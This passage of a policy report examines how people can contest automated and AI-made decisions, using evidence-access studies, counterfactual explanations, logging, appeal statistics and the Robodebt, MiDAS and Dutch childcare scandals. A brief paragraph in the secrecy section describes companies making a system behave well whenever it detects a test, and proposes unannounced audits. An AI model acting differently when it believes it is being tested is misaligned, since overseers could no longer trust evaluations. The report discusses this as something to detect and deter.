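| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Full access seems to do worse than partial access only because all six failures were claims against online platforms, which the law can bar however strong the evidence. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post, although the Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on other grounds.

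The quality of the explanation made little difference. Challengers with access to evidence won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

The large gap between 93% with any access and 9% without it does not show that disclosure causes challenges to succeed. Lawyers turn down clients whose claims they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges this and makes no causal claim.

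The classification also has problems. Stewart classified every case alone, though a second pass over 50 cases two weeks later gave the same level of access in 47. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim and as having none if they had only a general complaint. Specific claims are presumably more likely to win regardless of access, so this rule may have produced part of the contrast. The paper also gives the number of failures with access as seven, eight or nine in different places.

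The unresolved cases matter more. If every unresolved case with access failed and every one without access succeeded, the success rate would be 72% with access and 64% without. That is very unlikely, but the comparison depends heavily on only 11 resolved cases without access.

The successful challengers used evidence to check the facts about themselves, to compare their treatment with other people's, or to test how the system responded to different inputs. The tutoring company iTutorGroup settled a case for $365,000 in 2023 after the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared results for many applicants and found that the company's software filtered out older ones. Eric Loomis had no such evidence when he challenged the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. He could not find out how the program had weighted its inputs, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the score's use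 in 2016.

### What a counterfactual explanation hides

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Software usually generates one by searching for the smallest change to the input that reverses the output. This search takes little compute, requires only black-box access, and gives people a sentence they can understand.

The housing claimant's recorded income was 1,700 and the limit is 1,500, so the smallest change that would have reversed the decision is a reduction of 200. The agency could truthfully write, "You would have qualified with 200 less income." But this explanation relies on the 1,700 being correct, and the claimant's real income is 1,100, already 400 below the limit. A claimant who trusted the letter might cut their working hours and unnecessarily lose 200 a month.

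A claimant who knew the limit could add the 200 to it to get 1,700 and see that the agency's figure was 600 too high, but they would still have to guess where the 600 came from. The input record would show them, provided it listed the payments separately.

Alice Huang and Thomas Grote make a similar point in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual explanation might happen to reveal the mistake, but the bank could find it more easily and reliably by asking her whether its record is correct.

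Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing a forbidden reason. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. A program that looks for the smallest change may report only the extra year, and an employer who wants to avoid a lawsuit has good reason not to disclose more. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it is a larger change by the program's measure.

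Someone would also have to test combinations of characteristics. An employer's model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with six there are 63.

Stewart therefore proposes that affected people choose the changes themselves. Someone who receives an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered inputs to the version of the system that made it. In Stewart's example, a hiring program with a pass mark of 0.60 gives a 58-year-old applicant, Maria, a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though Maria would not win automatically.

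Few people would know which changes to try. Stewart suggests a standard set of 10 to 15 tests, which would leave most of the 50 tests for applicants to check their own suspicions. Huang and Grote propose adding case workers with legal and technical knowledge, who might notice, for example, that an applicant's bipolar disorder could have affected a personality test.

### Advice for next time or grounds for reversal

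Researchers use "recourse" to mean advice on how to get a better decision in future, such as paying off a debt before applying again. Such advice is based on the original decision being right, whereas a person who contests a decision suspects it was wrong and often needs different information. Advice is useful only if it concerns something a person can change, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns something they can't, such as their age.

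Even an explanation that reveals odd behaviour may not justify a reversal. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König consider a refused applicant who learns that a nearly identical applicant would have been approved. If the two deserve the same treatment, the system has made a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval. They identify three stronger grounds for reversing a decision:

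- Incorrect inputs. If the agency replaces 1,700 with 1,100 and the refusal becomes an approval, it can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model.
- Overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the system never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.
- Disagreement among equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity.

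To illustrate the third ground, suppose a lender could have used any of ten equally accurate models, six of which would refuse an applicant and four of which would approve. If the applicant deserves approval, six of the models are wrong; if not, four are. A lender that picked a model at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of picking one that misjudges this applicant.

This reasoning assumes that the inputs are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. It is also hard to apply to a hosted language model, because the housing agency cannot train nine alternatives. The agency could run the claim through other companies' models, but they would differ in too many ways for the calculation to be valid.

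A 40% chance of error is a good reason to review a decision, but a weak reason to reverse it without a review. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. They think a controller should provide enough evidence to trigger a review. The bank statement and the input record would together be enough to trigger a review and overturn the decision.

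### Narrow and broad definitions of contestability

Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count a demand for review, correction or a rerun as a demand for revocation. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues use the term much more broadly, to mean that a system is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. Almada had similarly argued in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) that the means to contest decisions should be a requirement at every stage.

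The narrow definition helps the agency decide what to send a refused claimant. A report on the model's accuracy across 10,000 claims may help experts judge whether the agency should use it, but it will not help one person find the missing explanation for 600. If both kinds of information counted as contestability, the agency could publish only the report and say it had done its duty. The narrow definition also separates the burdens of proof, so the agency and developer have to show that the model is reliable, while the claimant only has to point to an error in their own case.

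The case for the broad definition is that some errors happen long before anyone receives a refusal. Whoever writes the system prompt decides whether repayments count as income, and a claimant who appeals can object only after the system has applied that choice to hundreds of people, most of whom may never appeal. Huang and Grote also exclude decisions in which a person has the final say, which are common in public services.

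Taken literally, the narrow definition would even cover a claimant who had all the evidence but no body to hear the challenge. Huang and Grote accept that a successful challenge also needs suitable legal arrangements, but their definition leaves these out. It therefore helps an agency decide what to put in a refusal letter but is little help in deciding how to build its service. A law that adopted only this definition would help a claimant who appeals but do little for later claimants.

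### Records a controller has to keep

People can use a right to evidence only if the evidence still exists. Alfrink and colleagues recommend recording the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules at the time of each decision. A system built on a hosted language model needs a few more records, and the agency may not be able to keep all of them.

| Record | What it would show in the housing case | What the agency may lack |
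|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | The 1,700, and who or what supplied the extra 600 | Nothing, if it logs what it sends |
| Model version | Which model assessed the claim | The exact version, if the developer updates the model under the same name |
| System prompt | The limit and the agency's definition of income | The developer's own baseline instructions |
| Tool calls | Whether the model retrieved the right person's record | Details of tools that run on the developer's servers |
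| Reviewer's actions | Whether the caseworker opened the bank statement, and what they changed | Nothing, if its own software records them |
| Means of rerunning the decision | Whether an income of 1,100 would have led to approval | The old model, once the developer retires it |

Records of tool calls need to identify who was behind each action. Surapani and colleagues separate the person who made a request, the organisation that runs the agent, the agent itself, any sub-agents, and the service that carried out the action. They would also record what the agent was allowed to do and the source of the information that prompted the action. If the log shows only that "the agent's account" changed a claimant's income, nobody can tell whether a caseworker asked for the change or the model misread a document.

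Since a language model's answers can vary between runs, the agency could run the claim 20 times with an income of 1,700 and 20 times with 1,100. If the model refused the claim every time at 1,700 and approved it every time at 1,100, the wrong figure changed the outcome.

The agency can fill some of the gaps by contract. It could ask the developer to keep the model version fixed, give notice before any change, and provide access to the old version until the time for appeals has passed.

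Stewart would require organisations to keep their logs for three years and would hold missing evidence against them. Penalising an agency for missing evidence seems fair when it lost its own logs. It is harsher when the developer retired the model, but the claimant is even less able to prevent that, and the rule would give the agency a reason to negotiate a better contract. Without such a rule, poor records would make an agency harder to challenge.

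### Secrecy, privacy, gaming and cost

Trade secrecy does not justify withholding the housing claimant's recorded income, which is information about the claimant. Trade secrecy is a more serious objection to letting people test a system, since someone with enough queries may be able to reconstruct the model. Limiting the number of queries reduces this risk. Where a controller has a legitimate secret, Alfrink and colleagues suggest disclosing it to a trusted third party for inspection in a secure environment. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agency might use one to show that it had applied the same rule to everybody, but the proof would not show whether the rule was a good one.

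Privacy is the main difficulty with comparisons, because a claimant who asks how the agency treated similar people is asking about those people's finances. The agency could release figures for groups, or an independent reviewer could read the individual files and report the result. Repeated queries may also reveal sensitive information about other people, which is a reason to limit them, but each query the controller refuses makes the claimant less likely to find the evidence they need. Keeping records also creates a privacy risk, so the agency should delete bank details once nobody can appeal.

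People might also use what they learn to game the system, and Huang and Grote worry that those who are already privileged would be best placed to do so. The danger varies greatly between systems. A housing claimant gains little from knowing the income limit, since they still have to prove their income. But someone who learns exactly which transactions trigger a fraud alert can avoid making them, so Stewart would let only licensed representatives test such systems.

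A company could also cheat by making its system behave well whenever it detected a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual inputs and punish companies that treat test queries differently.

Stewart estimates, partly from figures on American credit reports, that the infrastructure for testing would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system. About 200 million American consumers file about 8 million credit report disputes a year. Each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle, for a yearly total of $40 million to $80 million, or 20 to 40 cents per consumer. The estimate may be optimistic, because correcting a credit report is usually simpler than testing a model, and case workers would cost extra.

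Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision. This is persuasive for the cheapest forms of disclosure, because an agency that can afford to run a model can afford to show people the facts it used about them. Demanding ten alternative models for every small refusal would be unreasonable, so what a controller must provide beyond those facts should depend on the stakes.

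### Contestability by design

Alfrink and colleagues reviewed 19 academic sources and drew from them five features that make a system easier to contest. The housing agency could apply them as follows:

| Feature | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Have a second program calculate income from bank data, and send any disagreement to a caseworker |
| Interactive control | Let caseworkers correct the income, and let claimants add a note about an unusual payment |
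| Explanations | Tell claimants the income used, its sources, the limit, the reason for the rule and how to appeal |
| Human review on request | Have someone with the power to reverse the refusal discuss the evidence with the claimant |
| Tools for scrutiny | Publish how the system works, how often it errs and how it compares with caseworkers alone |

The second program would help only if it used a different source, because taking the 1,700 from the same record would repeat the mistake. Human review would also work better if claimants could act together. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publicising individual appeals, so that people can compare their treatment and find others with the same problem. The agency would have to remove identifying details first.

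They also describe six practices for the organisations that develop and run such systems:

- Safeguards before development: the agency assesses the likely harms and decides who may contest what, and who will answer them.
- Agonistic development, which treats disagreement as useful: claimants and welfare advisers argue with the agency about what should count as income before anyone writes the system prompt.
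- Quality assurance during development: the agency tests the system on old claims, including some with repayments, and asks caseworkers whether they could correct its mistakes.
- Quality assurance after deployment: the agency looks for patterns in successful appeals. Three appeals about repayments would be a reason to search for other claims with the same error.
- Risk mitigation: the agency teaches caseworkers and claimants what the system can and cannot do.
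- Third-party oversight: an ombudsman or a charity inspects the system and helps people to challenge it.

Early debate could have prevented the version of the housing error in which the model added a separate repayment to income, because a welfare adviser would probably have asked about repayments. Debate would have been less likely to catch a single wrong entry in one person's record, so the agency also needs a way to correct decisions afterwards.

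Consultation can become a formality if the agency has already made its choices, and claimants have less power than officials. Instead of a single meeting, Alfrink and colleagues recommend a continuing argument in which the agency must account for its choices. They expect their framework to suit local public services, but they did not test it, and many of their sources offer proposals that had not been tried in practice. If the model is hosted, claimants can argue with the agency about its prompt, records and appeals procedure, but they have less influence over the model itself because the developer has usually trained it long before the agency consults them.

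## Does contesting a decision work in practice?

Most people never challenge a decision made against them, but those who do often succeed. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance and European social media, because regulators require companies in both fields to report appeals. Only some of these figures separate automated decisions from human ones.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

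Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers often require approval before a patient receives expensive treatment, and some use AI to help review the requests. In 2024, the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

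The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people object when an online platform removes their post, closes their account or leaves up something they reported. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) gives unusually full figures, including how many of the original decisions were automated. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post by Maynard, adds up what the largest platforms reported for the following six months.

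| Decisions | Total | Challenged | Reversed | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 4.1 million | About 470,000 (11.5%) | About 380,000 (80.7% of appeals) | Not reported separately |
| Instagram accounts closed in the EU, January to June 2025 | 43.7 million | 11.9 million | 4.6 million (39% of complaints) | 92% |
| Instagram posts and other unpaid content removed in the EU, same period | 14.3 million | 1.5 million | 560,000 (37% of complaints) | 86% |
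| Decisions by the largest platforms in the EU, July to December 2025 | Not given | 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome | 17.7 million (39% of complaints) | Not reported separately |

Some of the Instagram complaints concern decisions from earlier periods, so dividing one column by another gives only approximate rates. The last row leaves out 17.8 million complaints about Google Search, for which Google reported no outcomes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), which covers a longer period, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

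Success rates vary widely between companies. In Maynard's figures, the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, the share of successful appeals ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, where the government decides and far fewer treatments need approval, only 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022.

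A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. KFF notes that the appeal may have supplied a document missing from the original request. Even so, the patient has had to wait for treatment that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

### What the success rate does not reveal

It is tempting to read the Medicare figure as saying that four refusals in five are wrong. But it describes only the refusals that somebody appealed, and nobody chose those at random. If every reversal counts as an error and every failed appeal as a correct refusal, the true error rate must lie between these limits:

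- lowest: reversed appeals ÷ all refusals = 11.5% × 80.7% ≈ 9%
- highest: (reversed appeals + refusals nobody appealed) ÷ all refusals ≈ 9% + 88.5% ≈ 98%

The published figures are compatible with any rate in between. The rate would be near the bottom of that range if doctors appeal only when sure of winning, and much higher if the people who give up are mostly too ill or discouraged to continue. Both probably happen. There is better reason to suspect that unchallenged decisions are more often right on Instagram, since many closed accounts presumably belong to spammers who open another instead of appealing.

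The choice of denominator also matters. Meta reports that it later restored 4.1% of the items its software had acted against on Facebook and Instagram. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 39% of complaints that got an Instagram account back, because it counts every automated action, including those that nobody disputed. Meta also warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For Instagram content, the restoration rate was 22.1% in Danish and 6.1% in Spanish. This could be because the software is much worse at Danish or because Danish speakers complain more, but the figures don't show which.

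A random sample of refusals that nobody appealed could show how often such refusals are wrong. If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen unappealed Medicare refusals and found 120 of them wrong, the error rate among all unappealed refusals would be about 30%, give or take 4.5 percentage points, or roughly 1.1 million wrong refusals. Reviewing 400 cases is little work compared with reviewing all 4.1 million refusals, and an insurer could do it every year to measure its error rate.

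### Suspended accounts and rulings without evidence

Users who lose a complaint to a platform can take it to one of several certified out-of-court bodies at little or no cost, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided.

That percentage is probably much less impressive than it looks. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the busiest bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of these, the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. When it could examine the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, so users won 59%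 of these cases. Counting the default rulings as wins would raise the rate to 88%.

Users who contest account suspensions fare worst. More than 5,000 eligible users asked Appeals Centre Europe to review a suspension. The centre received the evidence and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of these cases, and it overturned about a third of those suspensions. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre says platforms sometimes claim that they cannot find the post that led to the suspension, which would mean they kept no usable record of the reason for it.

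The rulings also do not bind the platforms, which only have to "engage in good faith". *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from several bodies. At User Rights, a German body, the content ended up as the body had recommended in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and under 7% against Meta. Two of the article's writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms cooperating more, but that interest does not easily explain the gap between TikTok and Meta.

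Some users have had more success going to journalists than using Meta's appeal form. MyJoyOnline reports that Meta frequently lifted bans after the BBC raised individual cases. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* describes two women in Maryland who recovered their accounts after the station contacted Meta, which had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. A teacher quoted in CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* said Meta refused his appeal within minutes, and he concluded that no person had read it. These are anecdotes about people who found a reporter, but an appeal process is not working well if contacting a television station is more effective.

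Meta's Oversight Board, a panel the company funds, recently reviewed an account ban for the first time. It upheld the ban because the user had made severe threats, but raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts in general.

### Robodebt

Individual appeals can succeed and still leave a faulty system running, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had truthfully reported no income and claimed benefits. The government demanded money back unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

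People who received these demands recognised the error almost immediately, and by the end of 2016 many were complaining publicly. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that averaging could not legally establish a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The government did not appeal his decisions. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, hundreds of thousands of other people never learned that they could make the same argument.

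The government stopped the averaging only after people brought test cases in the Federal Court with Victoria Legal Aid. In the first case, it reduced the debt to zero before the court could rule. In November 2019, more than three years after the scheme began, it conceded in the second case, Deanna Amato's, that the debt was unlawful. Days earlier, it had announced that it would no longer rely on averaging alone.

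A class action over the money followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, revealed in its 2023 report how officials had gone ahead with the method despite legal advice from 2014 that it needed a change in the law.

### MiDAS

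In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not worked. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking. Someone who didn't answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

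Many people learned they had been accused of fraud only when they lost money, after the deadline to appeal had passed. Lawyers and a university legal clinic noticed the pattern because so many clients told the same story. A federal lawsuit began in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year.

The agency then reviewed its past findings, including those nobody had appealed. By 2017 it had found that about 85% of roughly 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were about 44% of some 22,600 in which a person had played some part. Appeal statistics cannot provide these error rates because they cover only appealed cases. The lower rate in the second group suggests that human involvement helped, but not nearly enough, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Compensation took much longer. In 2022 the state agreed to a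 $20 million settlement of a separate class action filed in 2015.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for investigation and treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials made the final decisions, but the model gave them a score with no reasons. The authority then applied the law so strictly that a parent who failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

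Many parents appealed and lost. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent could prove exactly what had happened and still owe everything. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to this reading for too long.

Other people had to uncover the problem. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spotted the pattern among families who used the same childminding agency. In August 2017 the national ombudsman found that the authority had treated 232 of those families unfairly and recommended compensation, which the authority resisted. Reporting by *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and persistent questions from two members of parliament kept attention on the case. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state has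 since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and compensating them has taken years.

### Individual appeals and collective challenge

An individual appeal is usually the fastest way to correct one decision, but appeals alone did not stop the system in any of these three scandals. The Australian tribunal's rulings applied only to the people who had appealed, many people in Michigan missed their chance to appeal, and Dutch judges shared the authority's mistaken view.

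Group litigation is slow, but it can make a government defend its method instead of quietly dropping a single debt that is hard to defend. Inquiries can find out what officials knew, usually long after the damage. Ombudsmen are quicker and cost claimants nothing, but they depend heavily on cooperation from the agencies they investigate. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017 and mostly recommended better communication and administration. The royal commission later found that departments had misled the ombudsman about the scheme's legality.

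Organised groups can also use procedures designed for individuals. Three civil-society organisations sent Appeals Centre Europe large numbers of disputes about hate speech that platforms had left online. The centre reviewed the content in more than 1,000 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. The organisations use the results to document patterns, such as hate speech in Slovak that automated filters miss. The disputes have largely failed to get the posts removed, as the centre knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform carried out its ruling.

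Lawyers and experts matter most when the method used to make decisions is flawed. Lawfare describes a woman with severe physical disabilities who struggled to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it began using an automated process to assess people's needs. In a class action by other disabled residents, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's formula for setting care budgets was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

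### Secret scores in court: Houston's teachers and Eric Loomis

Houston's school district rated teachers partly with a program, owned by the company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union argued that nobody could check the scores, because SAS kept its software and calculations secret. Even the union's expert, who had more access than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores.

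The federal judge let the due-process claim go to trial. A teacher facing dismissal has a constitutionally protected interest in the job, and without a way to verify the score, an unnoticed mistake in data entry or code could end a career. The district had also said that it would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because doing so could change everyone else's. The judge accepted that SAS was entitled to its trade secrets, but he thought that a public body that cannot reconcile a secret method with due process has to give up the policy.

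This was not a final judgment, and the judge rejected the union's other constitutional claims. But the district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of Loomis's COMPAS risk score in sentencing him. The court reasoned that Loomis could check his own questionnaire answers and the public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It ordered that future reports containing COMPAS scores warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders disproportionately as high-risk.

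One difference is that the score mattered more in Houston, which could treat it as the main reason for dismissing a teacher. Still, the Wisconsin reasoning is weak. Checking the inputs would expose a wrong date of birth but not a wrong weight in the formula, and a judge who reads that a method may be biased cannot tell how much to discount its score. It is also odd that the teachers' jobs got more protection than Loomis's liberty.

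### Do appeals make decisions feel fairer?

Researchers have mostly tested appeals by asking people how fair a process seems, and their results differ. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment on social media moderation. None of the appeals improved participants' views of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control. The participants' written appeals help explain why. They disputed the particular decision, but many also objected to automated moderation itself or to how inconsistently the platform applied its rules, and an appeal form can't fix either.

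Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge an imaginary loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a chance to contest it. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, while explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight alone affected perceived fairness.

Lyons and colleagues (2022) had participants choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. One reason they gave was that such a review seemed most likely to end in their favour, so what they called fair depended partly on whether they expected to win.

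None of these experiments tested whether wrong decisions were corrected. Claimants might rate a courteous hearing highly even if it almost never changes a decision, and a Medicare patient may win an appeal after weeks of delay and still feel badly treated. An agency should measure both satisfaction and how often its appeals correct errors, and should not treat the first as evidence of the second.

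### Who carries the burden of appealing?

Critics of individual rights to contest say that these rights mainly help people with time, confidence and education, and that those who most need a benefit are often least able to fight for it. Michigan's ten-day questionnaires support this criticism. Complaining can also be risky. By Maynard's count, YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions in six months for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Some of those complaints were surely spam, but the suspensions may well deter users with genuine grievances. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) reports the argument that the operator should have to prove its decision fair, rather than the affected person having to prove it wrong.

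Help from a lawyer makes a large difference in some settings and very little in others. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) randomly offered free representation by Harvard law students to 207 people appealing over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. About 76% of those offered representation won, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many in the second group found help elsewhere. Everyone in the study had already sought legal help, so the result is weak evidence about people who never seek it. In a later trial with 129 eviction cases, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who got only limited help. Neither trial involved automated decisions, but a dispute over a hidden formula is surely closer to the kind where expert help matters.

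With automatic review, people don't have to request a review of a decision that affects them. Medicare Advantage does this in part. An insurer that rejects a patient's appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. But the patient has to file the first appeal, so the rule doesn't reach the 88.5% of refusals that nobody disputes.

Michigan's review of old fraud findings went further, as did Australia's decision in 2020 to refund Robodebt payments to hundreds of thousands of people without requiring each to prove an error. The Netherlands instead required affected parents to register for compensation by the end of 2023. Roughly 70,000 people registered, many more than the government has recognised as victims, so some care is needed to separate genuine victims from others. But registration is an unnecessary hurdle when the records already identify the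 people affected, as with the housing agency's 240 misread claims.
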